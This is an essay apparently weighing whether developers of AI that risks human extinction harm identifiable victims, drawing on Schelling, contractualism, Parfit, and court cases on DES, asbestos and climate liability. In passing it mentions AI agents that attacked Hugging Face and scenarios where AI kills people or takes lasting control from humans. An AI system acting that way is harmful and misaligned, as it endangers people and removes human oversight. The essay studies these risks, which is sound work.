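Some people at risk can be identified by name, such as a fisherman who has never heard of superintelligence but would be listed in a census along with his neighbours. People who deny the risk to someone like him usually say that he won't be harmed. This is a claim about probability, so it can be tested against evidence.

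A statistical victim is a person who will be harmed, or is likely to be, but whom nobody can name in advance. People deny such victims by saying "show me one", but being unable to name a victim in advance is no reason to think that nobody will die.

Some victims don't exist yet but will exist whatever we do. The fisherman's sister, say, is pregnant, and her baby is due in March. People tend to postpone concern for such victims, reasoning that somebody will have solved the problem by the time they are born. This resembles the postponement that researchers found among shoplifters. Somebody may solve the problem, but the baby's claim not to be poisoned at the age of six is no weaker because she hasn't been born.

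The fisherman's great-grandchildren are a different case, because what we do now affects which people will be born. A developer can say that those particular people would never have existed without the development of AI. This is often true, and it is harder to answer.

(Extinction would also mean that a great many people never exist at all. Philosophers disagree about whether they would be victims.)

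The denials do the most damage when a speaker applies one to the wrong group. "We can't weigh the interests of people who don't exist" may be a fair remark about the year 2300, but it is no reply to the fisherman, who is already alive. Sykes and Matza's phrase "vague abstraction" describes the result quite well, since the speaker has lost sight of a living man by talking about people who may never be born.

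### A pill and a dam

The difference between statistical victims and the possible victims of extinction is easiest to see with numbers. In one imaginary city, a million people take a new pill, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from it. Another city of a million lies below a dam that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting, which would kill everyone.

| | The pill | The dam |
|---|---|---|
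| Each person's chance of death | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that nobody dies | Practically zero | 99.99% |
| Usual number of deaths | Between 80 and 120 | None |
| Deaths if things go wrong | About 100 | 1,000,000 |

The pill and the dam each cause 100 expected deaths. The pill gives each of a million people a 1/10,000 chance of dying, and the dam has a 1/10,000 chance of killing a million people. The pill's risks are independent, so the chance that it kills nobody is 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times, a decimal with 43 zeros before the first other digit. The dam is a correlated risk, one that strikes everyone exposed or no one, so the chance that it kills nobody is 9,999 in 10,000.

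The two managers can therefore honestly say opposite things. The maker of the pill can say "I don't know who will die" but not "probably nobody will die". The dam's engineer can say that probably nobody will die, and he'd be right 9,999 times in 10,000. But he can't say that the victims are unknown, because if there are any, they are the people in the city, whose names he could list.

Extinction caused by AI is like the dam. Everyone alive is exposed, and what nobody knows is whether there will be any victims. So the complaint that the victims are faceless gets the situation backwards. (A lesser catastrophe, such as an engineered disease that killed fifty million people, would lie somewhere in between, since a great many would die together but nobody could say beforehand which.)

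Denial is also easier with the dam than with the pill. The pill will kill a hundred people, and somebody will investigate their deaths. An engineer who looks after the dam for forty years, with the same risk each year, has a 99.6% chance of retiring without a death, and he will then sincerely believe that he ran a safe dam.

### What a statistical life is worth

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1968 that if a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas, the post office will be swamped with coins to save her. But if people hear that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and slightly more patients will die, "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks". The patients will be just as dead as the girl would have been. They are missing only a name and a hair colour. (Psychologists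 have since tested how much difference a name makes.)

Schelling's essay introduced the phrase "value of a statistical life", which government economists now routinely use to compare the costs and benefits of safety measures. According to Banzhaf (2014), in *Retrospectives*, Schelling's crucial move was to think about risks rather than individual lives, hoping to avoid the "moral thicket" of putting a price on life, but this "only thickened it".

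*Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* takes a programme that would lower the risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 100,000 people, and so would save ten statistical lives. The benefit is the total those 100,000 people would pay for the reduction. If each would pay £300, an invented figure, the programme is worth £30 million, or £3 million for each life it is expected to save. The £3 million reflects what people would pay for a little more safety, as they do when they buy a better car, and is not a price at which anyone has sold his life. According to the paper, almost all actual evaluations of safety programmes used cruder methods, often valuing each life saved at the person's lifetime earnings, which would make a pensioner's life worth almost nothing.

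Schelling's approach treats statistical victims as people whose deaths matter, which the demand to "show me one" does not, but it works badly for extinction. If each resident considers only her own risk, which is the same in both cities, the pill and the dam get the same value. Most people would probably also care whether their children and everybody they know would die with them. The method doesn't work for large risks either. A 10% chance of death is a thousand times as large as a 1 in 10,000 chance, but a person who would pay £300 to avoid the small risk can't pay £300,000 to avoid the large one if she doesn't have it. And because the fisherman has less money than an investor in San Francisco, his danger would count for less.

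### When nobody in particular is worse off

A more philosophical version of "show me one" doesn't rely on ignorance. *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (Hare 2012) starts from cases in which a wrong has an obvious victim. If I feed you contaminated meat, ignore your SOS or steal your things, I wrong you. On his website, Caspar Hare summarizes his question as whether people who keep their money instead of giving it to charity may comfort themselves with the thought that this leaves nobody worse off.

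Sometimes there may be no fact, even an unknown one, about who the victim is. Suppose you keep £1,000 that you might have given to a charity that hands out mosquito nets. With the money, the charity would have ordered more nets, and some child would probably have lived. Which child would have depended on the order of the deliveries, the weather on the road and a clerk's mood, and perhaps nothing in the world settles how all that would have gone. If nothing does, it isn't true of any particular child that she would have lived if you had given the money.

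This is an odd consolation. A drug company that held back a vaccine from ten million people could offer the same one if small accidents would have decided who caught the disease, and thousands more people would still have died. At most, the reasoning shows that some serious failures have no particular victim. Someone who thinks every wrong must have one can either give up that belief or deny that withholding the vaccine was wrong, which is very hard to do given the deaths.

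Extinction would not raise this puzzle. If AI killed everyone next year, the fisherman would be an identifiable victim, because he would otherwise probably have been alive. The same is true of his neighbours and almost everyone else.

### Whether unidentified people have weaker claims

The most careful debate about this is among contractualists. Contractualism, which the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, holds that an act is right if it can be justified to each person by principles that no one could reasonably reject. It forbids adding up many people's small complaints to outweigh one person's large one. For example, contractualists would save one person's life rather than spare any number of other people a mild headache.

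The trouble starts when outcomes are uncertain. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) describes an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and there are several vaccines. One would save every child but permanently paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child, independently of the others, a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand would be expected to die.

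Scanlon originally judged such choices ex post, by what happens to people afterwards. With a million children in the lottery, each facing a 0.1% chance of death, somebody is practically certain to die, and that child will have a much stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. On this view, we ought to paralyse a leg of every child instead. Frick judges such choices ex ante, by each child's prospects beforehand, and reduces a complaint in proportion to the chance that the harm won't happen. The risk of death then gives a child a weaker complaint than a paralysed leg would, so we ought to choose the lottery.

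His main argument considers one child at a time. Let a life in full health be worth 10 to Ann, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The vaccine that paralyses gives her 8 for certain. The lottery gives her

0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99

Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the lottery for her, and the same is true of each of the other 999,999 children. If Ann is unlucky, we can still tell her parents that we did what was best for her given what we knew. Rüger finds this argument "very seductive", and Scanlon credits Frick with changing his mind.

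Frick contrasts the lottery with a vaccine that is certain to fail for 1,000 children whose genes the doctors have already tested. Those children would know that we were choosing their deaths, so their complaints count in full. Rüger asks what happens if the computer loses the test results. The same 1,000 children would still die, but each of the million would now seem to have only a 0.1% chance of being one of them. On Frick's view, losing the results would make the vaccine acceptable.

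Another of Rüger's cases makes the same point more brutally. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass. He will either shoot at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose glass will stop the bullets but splinter and slightly disfigure the people behind it. You have to choose for him, or he kills everyone. If you can see Zeta in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. A disfigured hostage has a life worth 9.5 instead of 10, and each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Their prospects are:

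- if he shoots at the 25 boxes: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52
- if he shoots at the ordinary box: 25/26 × 10 + 1/26 × 0 ≈ 9.62

Every hostage has better prospects if the villain shoots at the ordinary box, so on Frick's view you should let the villain kill whoever is in it to spare the others some scars. Frick could accept this, since he describes his view as "counting the numbers without aggregating". Rüger thinks it is the kind of sacrifice that contractualism was meant to rule out, and can't see why painting the glass should matter. He prefers an amended ex post view.

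Other philosophers have looked for a way between the two. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by the objective risk rather than by what the chooser happens to know, which should restore the doomed children's full complaints even after the computer loses the file. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harms people end up suffering and the risks they live under. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises a further objection, that the ex ante view can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should get reasonable compensation for the harm they suffer. Beforehand, every child in the lottery had the same tiny complaint, so it is unclear why the parents of a child who died should be able to claim anything that their neighbours can't.

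A victim's name matters less here than it seems to. Frick also imagines a miner, Jones, who is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for 100 other miners, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones. As Rüger points out, Frick's argument favours Jones because he faces certain death while each of the others faces a small risk, not because we know his name. If there were a thousand other miners, so that rescuing Jones meant about twenty more deaths on average, Frick admits that his view "goes too far" and that some other moral principle is needed.

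### Small claims and large catastrophes

All the people below the dam have names, but their claims are weak on both views. Judged ex ante, each person's complaint is only one ten-thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death, as with the pill. Judged ex post, the pill's victims have a much stronger claim, because somebody is practically certain to die and that person's complaint counts in full. The claims of the people below the dam stay weak, because most ex post views discount for the chance that nobody dies at all.

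In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) imagines that eight million New Yorkers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of all being killed, 100 Texans will certainly die, and you can help only one group. Helping the New Yorkers saves 800 people on average, but the most popular versions of the ex ante and ex post views imply that you should save the Texans. Francis thinks this is a mistake. Even if a lottery were certain to pick 800 of those New Yorkers and kill them, the ex ante view would imply that you should save a single Californian instead, because each New Yorker's risk would be so small. Francis calls that conclusion "surely false" and argues that a small risk of death must always count for something against a certain death, so enough people at small risk can outweigh a few who are certain to die.

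If Francis is wrong, worrying about remote catastrophes may be a luxury. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) gives an example involving AI. Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay either to treat ten dying patients or for research on AI security. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe kills a country of 100 million people, saving 50 lives on average. Curran argues that anyone sceptical about adding up small claims has reason to choose the ten patients, and that the same reasoning counts against most efforts to help people in the very far future. In her chapter *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, she concludes that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the very far future.

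This doesn't carry over well to a developer who might quote it, because Arthur is deciding whom to rescue and the developer is deciding whether to create a danger. Even if a man has no duty to spend his savings on water filters for strangers, he may not contaminate their water.

The strength of these claims also depends on the size of the risk. On the scale that Rüger uses for Ann, a 10% chance of death is a loss of one point out of ten. That is half as bad as a paralysed leg and twice as bad as the hostages' scars, and everyone alive would bear it. If Hubinger's figure is right, these claims are not trivial even after the discount. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the loss is 0.038 points, about a thirteenth as bad as the scars, and sceptics about adding up claims would have a real case for ignoring it if someone else were otherwise certain to die.

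The people whom AI is supposed to save usually cannot be identified in advance either. No doctor can point to a patient who will certainly live if a company releases its next model in May and certainly die if it waits until November. If the claims of unidentified people count for little, the claims of the future cancer patients in developers' speeches must count for just as little as those of future victims.

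### Parfit and the people who would not have existed

The excuse about great-grandchildren comes from the non-identity problem, a well-known puzzle in moral philosophy. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a girl who decides to have a child although she is very young and can give him only a bad start in life. Others tell her to wait, because having a child now would be worse for the child. But if she waited, she would have a different child, and this one would never exist. So unless his life is so bad that it is worse than no life at all, her decision isn't worse for him.

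Parfit then applied the same reasoning to an entire community choosing an energy policy. The Risky Policy makes people slightly richer for two centuries but causes a catastrophe later. It also changes what jobs people take, where they live, whom they meet and when they have children. A child conceived a month later would come from a different egg and sperm and be a different person. After two centuries, perhaps nobody alive would have existed under the safer policy. If so, the people hurt by the catastrophe can't say that the policy made them worse off, provided that their lives were worth living until it struck.

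The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces the problem to the common intuition that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. Given this intuition and the facts about conception, the reckless policy seems to wrong nobody. The intuition is weaker than the AI argument's premise because it requires only that there be a victim, not that anyone can name them.

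Parfit wrote that we may still believe the girl should have waited, since the later child would have had a better start. Tomlin (2022), in *Impure Non-Identity Problem*, calls what goes wrong in such cases an "impersonal loss", meaning that someone comes to exist who has lower wellbeing than another person who would have existed instead. Many philosophers object to impersonal losses without identifying anyone who was harmed. But some impersonal theories lead to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people.

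Others try to explain the wrong as one done to a particular person. Katz notes that a number of philosophers think Scanlon's contractualism can get around or even solve the problem. It probably appeals to them because a person can ask whether we were justified in treating whoever would be in his position this way, even if he is no worse off.

The non-identity problem helps an AI company most in the kind of catastrophe that people discuss least, a lasting loss of human control in which nobody is killed. Someone born in 2150 into a world that machines run might have a tolerable life with no say in anything important. If AI had developed more slowly, his parents would never have met and he would not exist, so he can't complain that the developers left him worse off. He may well think that they had no right to decide this for him, and the non-identity problem doesn't answer that complaint.

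The excuse that victims owe their existence to the decision that harmed them helps much less with killing, because it covers only decisions made before the victim was conceived. Suppose you cause a traffic jam in which two strangers meet, and they later marry and have a son. If you run him over and kill him twenty years later, the fact that he owes his existence to your bad driving doesn't excuse you. Similarly, a company's decisions this year may affect which children exist in 2040, but if it releases a dangerous model that year, the ten-year-olds it endangers will exist whether or not it releases the model. Developers make such decisions every few months, so for each victim there will probably be a decision made after his birth.

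The excuse doesn't apply to people who are alive now, and on the shorter forecasts they would be most of the victims. Coxon's warning was about the end of this decade, and Hubinger's figure covers the next ten years. About 130 million babies are born each year and about 60 million people die. At those rates, a population of eight billion would grow to roughly 8.7 billion in ten years, and about 7.4 billion of those people, or 85%, are alive today. Some of the rest have already been conceived, like the sister's baby. At the same rates, people who don't exist yet would be most of the victims only if the catastrophe came more than about 42 years from now, in the late 2060s or after. The superforecasters' estimate runs to 2100, so it covers catastrophes both before and after that point.

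### People who are never born

If humanity ended in 2036, the people who would have lived afterwards would never exist. Curran cites an estimate by Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, two leading defenders of longtermism, that on very conservative assumptions at least 100 trillion people are still to come. If they count as victims, they outnumber the eight billion people who would die by 12,500 to one, so those deaths are a very small part of the loss.

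Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, argues that people who never come to exist are not victims of extinction. She considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, bring suffering or death to existing people, and cause psychological trauma. In her view, only the last two count for a contractualist. Contractualists hold that acts must be justifiable to people, and someone who never exists needs no justification. Frick also holds that merely possible people have no claim to be brought into existence.

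Everyday attitudes seem to support the view that people who are never born are not victims. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, uses the example of a third child she could have had but never did. If such a child were a victim, every couple who stopped at two children would have left victims, yet no one mourns the children these couples didn't have.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object that Finneron-Burns and Frick both assume that nobody can be harmed by not existing, and they find nothing in either moral theory that requires the assumption. A claim to exist would be unusual, but contractualism as such doesn't rule it out. Someone who believes in such claims can also explain why the couple with two children need not have a third. The third child's claim would have to be weighed against the pregnancy, expense and years of work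 the parents would take on, and these might normally outweigh it. A company that wiped out humanity by accident could not point to a comparable sacrifice.

The view that only actual people matter is also hard to maintain. Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, attacks this view, which he calls moral actualism, because it makes the morality of an act depend on whether somebody performs it. Suppose a couple know that any child they conceive this year will live in constant pain. According to moral actualism, the child's pain counts against conceiving him only if they do conceive him, since otherwise he is never an actual person. But surely his pain was the reason not to conceive him. So at least some people who never exist seem to matter when we decide, and a defender of the never-born will ask why a wretched life should count against creating someone if a happy life can't count in favour.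 Many people believe in that asymmetry, but philosophers have found it awkward to defend.

Antinatalists take the concern about bad lives much further. As Roberts describes their position, extinction would be obligatory even if the additional people would have been happy and made nobody else worse off. Few people find this believable, but the position shows that giving weight to possible people doesn't automatically favour bringing them into existence.

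We don't think either side has won. If people who are never born count, the case for caution about AI very quickly becomes overwhelming. That should make anyone nervous about resting the case on them, since so many careful people think they don't count at all. A developer who says the never-born aren't victims is taking a defensible position and isn't necessarily denying a victim. But the philosophers who defend that position still object to killing existing people, and on Hubinger's timetable most of the dead would be people alive today.

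## Harm that cannot be traced to one developer

Suppose an AI system kills millions of people alive today, and the survivors never find out whose system it was. The last premise of the argument about AI is that something counts as an injury only if others can trace it to its author. If that is true, nobody would have injured the dead.

A harm can have a victim and a culprit even if nobody can trace it to one developer. If a driver breaks a cyclist's leg and speeds off, and the police never find the car, the cyclist still has a broken leg and a driver still broke it. The opposite view appeals to people because they cannot assign blame without someone to blame, and a harm caused by AI could lack an obvious culprit for several different reasons.

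### How a harm loses its author

Sometimes one developer's system causes harm, but nobody can show whose system it was. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it in July because OpenAI traced them. If OpenAI had kept no records, or if the agents had been copies of a model that anyone can download, investigators might still be looking for the source.

In other cases several developers each raise the risk, and none of them does the damage alone. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from different companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, before people stepped in and reversed it. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, use the crash as an example of harm for which no one in particular is primarily responsible. They also imagine a slower and much worse case, in which companies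 pursuing ordinary commercial success automate their management to keep up with competitors. The automated companies trade mostly with one another and eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need, although nobody chose that outcome.

A harm may also be on its way whatever any one developer does, because a rival is about to cause it.

Extinction would also leave nobody to trace the harm. The premise that a company injures people only if the harm can be traced to it therefore has a grotesque consequence. If a company's AI killed everyone except one person, and the survivor could work out whose AI it was, the company would have injured billions, but it would have injured nobody if the AI then killed the survivor too.

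A developer is hard to hold to account when proof is missing or no one survives. Developers can keep records that let investigators trace a harm, and legislatures can decide before a disaster who is responsible for which risks. But when several developers contributed to a harm, or a rival was ready to do the same thing, it is also doubtful whether any single developer did much.

### Five developers and 77 million deaths

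Imagine five developers who each build a machine with a 1% chance of killing everyone. The chances are independent, so one machine's failure makes the others no likelier to fail. Humanity survives only if all five machines behave, and the chance that at least one doesn't is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.90%

If one developer stops, four machines remain:

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.94%

By carrying on, each of the five developers adds 0.96 percentage points to the risk, or about 77 million expected deaths among eight billion people. Having four competitors therefore does not excuse any of them.

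The five contributions of 0.96 points sum to 4.80, but the total is 4.90. The remaining tenth of a point is the chance that two or more machines would each have killed everyone, in which case no developer could have saved anybody by stopping alone. That chance amounts to nearly eight million expected deaths, and it grows as the machines become more dangerous.

| Risk from each machine | Total with five | Total with four | What one developer adds | Five contributions added up |
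|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.90% | 3.94% | 0.96 points | 4.80 points |
| 10% | 40.95% | 34.39% | 6.56 points | 32.81 points |
| 50% | 96.88% | 93.75% | 3.13 points | 15.63 points |

If each machine has a 50% chance of killing everyone, a developer who stops lowers the risk by only about three percentage points, less than half the reduction it would achieve if each machine carried a 10% risk. The excuse that stopping would make little difference therefore gets stronger as a developer's rivals become more reckless, which is a good reason to be suspicious of it.

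The effect of one developer's withdrawal also depends on whether the developers' risks are independent. Real developers use similar training methods and hire one another's staff, so their risks may be linked. Suppose they all rely on one technique for controlling their machines, and there is a 1% chance that the technique fails and every machine built with it turns deadly. The total risk is then 1% whether there are five developers or four, so no single developer's withdrawal reduces the 80 million expected deaths.

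A developer can also make its contribution to the risk look small by considering each release separately. Suppose that each new model release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. Five developers who each make four releases a year will make 500 in 25 years, and the total risk will again be about 4.9%. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives the example of nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of catastrophe at or below one in a million. A reactor has many components, each of which could fail on any day, so if there are many reactors, it doesn't take long to run such a risk a million times.

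### A rival who would do the same

Now suppose that if one developer stopped, a rival would hire its staff, buy its chips and build the same machine with the same 1% risk. The total risk is then 4.90% whether or not the developer stops. Its marginal contribution, the difference it makes, has fallen from 77 million expected deaths to none, although its machine is the same.

The developer's contribution disappears only if the rival is certain to step in. If the rival is 80% likely to do so, a fifth of the contribution remains, which is more than 15 million expected deaths. But if the rival would be careless and create a 2% risk, stopping would raise the total risk to about 5.9%, and the developer could say it was saving 77 million lives by going ahead.

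Denial becomes easy here because it depends only on a belief about what a rival would have done, which nobody can check. A drunk driver who says that nobody got hurt can at least go back and look at the road. All five developers can say that one of the other four, or some newcomer, would have done the same. They may all believe it, and then none of them takes responsibility for the 392 million expected deaths from the five machines.

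The claim that one's own restraint would make no difference is sometimes a sound defence. The blog post *When is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) argues that if everyone else is determined to cause a harm and certain to succeed whatever one person does, a sacrifice by that person would be futile and the fault lies with the others. This is a good defence for one decent person among wrongdoers, but a much worse one when all the supposed wrongdoers offer it too.

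It is hard to say whether a developer in this position harms anyone. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, compares several cases in which somebody causes an outcome that would have happened anyway. In one, a burglar hires thugs to break a shopkeeper's legs, but when they arrive a loan shark is already breaking them. People typically say that the loan shark harms the shopkeeper. In another, a hotel guest hands back an unused drinks coupon, and the receptionist gives it to a new arrival, who is made ill by the free drink. The receptionist had plenty of other coupons, and people typically say that the departing guest harmed no one. Northcott points out that the two cases have the same structure, and concludes that our judgments about such cases are unstable and depend heavily on how they are described.

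He argues that harm always involves a comparison, which speakers usually leave unstated. A developer who builds the machine has put everyone in danger compared with nobody building it, but has changed nothing compared with a rival building it. Norms often settle which comparison we have in mind. If a friend promises to water your plants and forgets, you compare what he did with watering them. You don't blame the Queen for not watering them, because she never promised to. With AI, appealing to norms is circular, because whether developers ought to be building the machines is the question we started with.

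### The harmless torturers

Parfit's best-known example of harm that cannot be traced to one person involves a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns a switch on his own victim's machine a thousand times a day. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by evening the victim is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse, so each can claim that he hurt nobody.

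Parfit thought each torturer acts just as wrongly as he used to. One explanation is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer adds a thousand tiny increases, which together amount to a great deal of suffering. The other is that each belongs to a group who together inflict severe pain. To choose between these explanations, Parfit imagined a day when only one torturer turns up, finds the victims already in fairly severe pain from natural causes, and presses his button. He does wrong if the tiny increases are what make the act wrong, but not if group membership is, because there is no group that day. Parfit was inclined to think the lone torturer does wrong, but he knew many people who disagreed.

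The question also arises outside torture chambers. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raised it about the many people whom the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak were said to have harmed slightly and imperceptibly.

AI developers are only partly like the torturers. A torturer's contribution is certain to happen but too small to feel. In the five-developer example, each developer adds about one chance in 104 that everyone dies, and a patient told of a risk that size would not call it imperceptible. The philosopher Julia Nefsky doubts that expected harm can explain what is wrong with one person's part in a collective harm. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports her view that a single person has either an extremely small chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a tiny one. She cites another philosopher, Mark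 Budolfson, who argues that a shopper may have reason to believe that slack in the supply chain will absorb her purchase. These doubts are serious for voters and shoppers, but they have little force against a handful of companies that could each change the total risk by about a percentage point.

### Shares, membership and risk

Dividing responsibility among the developers is the obvious way to keep it from vanishing. If five developers together create a 4.90% risk, each is responsible for a fifth of it, or 0.98 percentage points. When the risks are independent, this share is close to the marginal risk each developer adds. Unlike the marginal risk, it doesn't fall to zero when a rival is ready to take a developer's place.

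Parfit thought that people choose badly when they judge an act by their share of what a group achieves. Suppose a hundred miners are trapped, and it takes four people standing on a platform to raise the lift. Four have already volunteered. If you join them, your share of the rescue is twenty lives, but you could go elsewhere and save ten people on your own. Anyone who counts shares will join the platform, and the ten will die needlessly. Shares also shrink as more people take part. If four more companies joined the five without adding to the danger, each share would fall from 0.98 points to 0.54, so by this measure a developer could reduce its responsibility by recruiting competitors. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft from 1988, Parfit warns against assuming that there is a fixed quantity of blame to share out, since two people who commit a murder together don't each deserve half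 the blame that one would.

Some philosophers therefore hold people responsible for taking part. In 1984 Parfit imagined two gunmen who shoot him at the same moment, each with a shot that would have killed him on its own. Given what the other does, neither changes the outcome, but Parfit held that each acts wrongly because together they kill him. Kutz (2010), in *Complicitous Accountability*, argues that everyone who took part in the bombing of Dresden is implicated in the firestorm, because a person who intentionally participates in a wrong is accountable for it in some form. Kutz observes that if people answered only for the effects they produce, no individual would be accountable for the most far-reaching harms of modern life.

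The bomber crews meant to act together, but AI companies are trying to beat one another, and each would be glad if the others gave up. Kutz's principle therefore fits the staff of a single company better than it fits the industry. Parfit limited the group that does the harm to the smallest set of people who could have prevented it by all acting differently, which excludes bystanders such as Fred Astaire. If a rival is ready to take a company's place, that set has to include the rival, even if it hasn't built anything yet. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that participation can't be the core of the answer, because we need to know how a person's act matters to the outcome before other moral considerations can build on that.

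Parfit gave up the appeal to groups in the 1988 draft, writing that "the mistake was mine". Instead he judged each gunman by what the gunman had reason to believe his own act would do. A man who fires without knowing about the other gunman is attempting murder, and the other man's bullet doesn't excuse him. If the two agreed beforehand, each did wrong in agreeing, because agreeing made the other more likely to shoot.

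Parfit describes two situations in which people have made no agreement but can each see the harm coming. In a "flat valley", one person who changes course alone makes things neither better nor worse, so each ought to change if there is the slightest chance that enough others will too. On a "lower peak", one person who changes course alone makes things worse, so people need to know what the others will do. (A flat valley becomes a lower peak if changing course has even a small downside.) If a developer's rival would be just as careful, the developer is roughly in a flat valley, and "they would only replace us" is a weak reason to carry on. If the rival would be more careless, the developer is on a lower peak and has a real reason not to stop alone, but also a strong reason to get everyone to change course together, as Amodei proposed in September.

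The remaining answer is to hold each developer responsible for the risk its own machine carries, as judged when the developer decides to build it, whatever happens afterwards. In the five-developer example, that risk is 1%, whether or not there is a rival or a catastrophe. This answer handles the case of a rival best, because it doesn't require treating developers as a group or dividing responsibility among them, and because exposing other people to a risk can be wrong even if no harm follows.

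One problem with this answer is that nobody can calculate the 1% for a real machine. It also gives no credit to a careful company that has kept a careless one out of the market. That seems unfair if the company really did this, though it should have some evidence. The answer also treats a drunk driver who kills someone as no worse than one who hits nobody, which many people find hard to accept. Parfit thought that what a person deserves can't depend on this kind of luck and that we should try to change our reactions, although he admitted that they come naturally.

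### Pills, asbestos and a glacier

Courts have sometimes let victims recover damages for harm they couldn't trace to one company. Judith Sindell blamed her tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken in pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and many years later she couldn't tell which had made her mother's pills. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), California's supreme court ruled that if she sued companies that together held a substantial share of the market, each would have to pay a part of her damages equal to its market share unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills. In Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly (1989), New York's highest court didn't allow that defence, because it measured liability by the risk each company had created for the public.

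Dividing liability by market share worked for DES because the pills were all alike, so a company that sold a tenth of them created about a tenth of the danger. AI models differ in how dangerous they are, so the most widely used model may be quite safe, and the most dangerous may belong to a company with hardly any customers.

The English case of Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services (2002) concerned workers who had breathed in asbestos at several jobs and later developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Doctors couldn't determine whose asbestos was responsible. Under the ordinary rules every worker would have lost, although every employer had been negligent. The House of Lords decided that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. Four years later, in Barker v Corus, it ruled that each employer should pay only for its share of the risk. If four employers had exposed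 a man equally and three had gone bankrupt, his family would receive a quarter of the damages. Parliament rejected this result, and within three months it passed an Act that let mesothelioma victims recover full damages from any one responsible employer.

These decisions show that a court can make people pay for a harm without tracing it to any one of them. But every claim concerned someone who was already ill. In Barker, Lord Hoffmann treated the risk itself as the damage, but still insisted that the exception applied only once the disease had appeared.

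In 2015 a Peruvian farmer, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, sued the German energy company RWE over a flood that had not yet happened. His house in Huaraz, in the Andes, stands below a glacial lake, and he feared that the melting glacier would cause a flood. He asked for 17,000 euros towards flood defences. According to SpaceDaily, he relied on a study that attributed 0.38% of all carbon emissions since the start of the industrial era to RWE. A court in Essen dismissed the case, but Noerr's *Lliuya v RWE* (2025) notes that the appeal court in Hamm disagreed with its view that one emitter among so many couldn't be held responsible.

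In May 2025 the Hamm court rejected his claim for a different reason, that the flood risk to the house was too low. EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025) reproduces part of the court's account. The judges said that an emitter of carbon dioxide may have to take preventive measures, and that if it refuses, a court can find it liable for the costs in proportion to its share of emissions, even before anyone has spent the money. They dismissed RWE's argument that every citizen could then be sued, because one person's emissions are too small to create liability. But they put the chance that floodwater would reach the house within 30 years at only about 1%, and found that the water would have been too shallow and slow to endanger the building.

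The judges reached that figure by preferring their own experts' analysis of local conditions to the method used by Lliuya's expert. That expert put the chance at 10% or even 20% because warming permafrost weakens the rock above the lake, according to Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025). Both sides claimed success. Germanwatch, which supported Lliuya, announced in *Groundbreaking climate ruling against RWE* (2025) that German law can make major emitters pay, while RWE's *Hamm Higher Regional Court rejects Peruvian plaintiff's appeal as unfounded* (2025) declared that the attempt to create a precedent had failed. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) notes that the remarks on liability don't bind other courts. The court also never assessed the science that links emissions to particular damage, according to Lexxion's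 *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025).

An AI developer might cite the 1% figure as reassurance, since it matches the risk from each machine in the five-developer example. But the ruling concerned a little water in one house, and the judges did not say how they would treat a 1% chance of losing the whole town. Critics can use the court's view that one contributor among thousands may owe a share of the cost of prevention. However, Lliuya's claim failed because the probability of harm was too low, and the probability of an AI catastrophe is likely to be harder to establish, since the experts in his case could at least inspect the lake.

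### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

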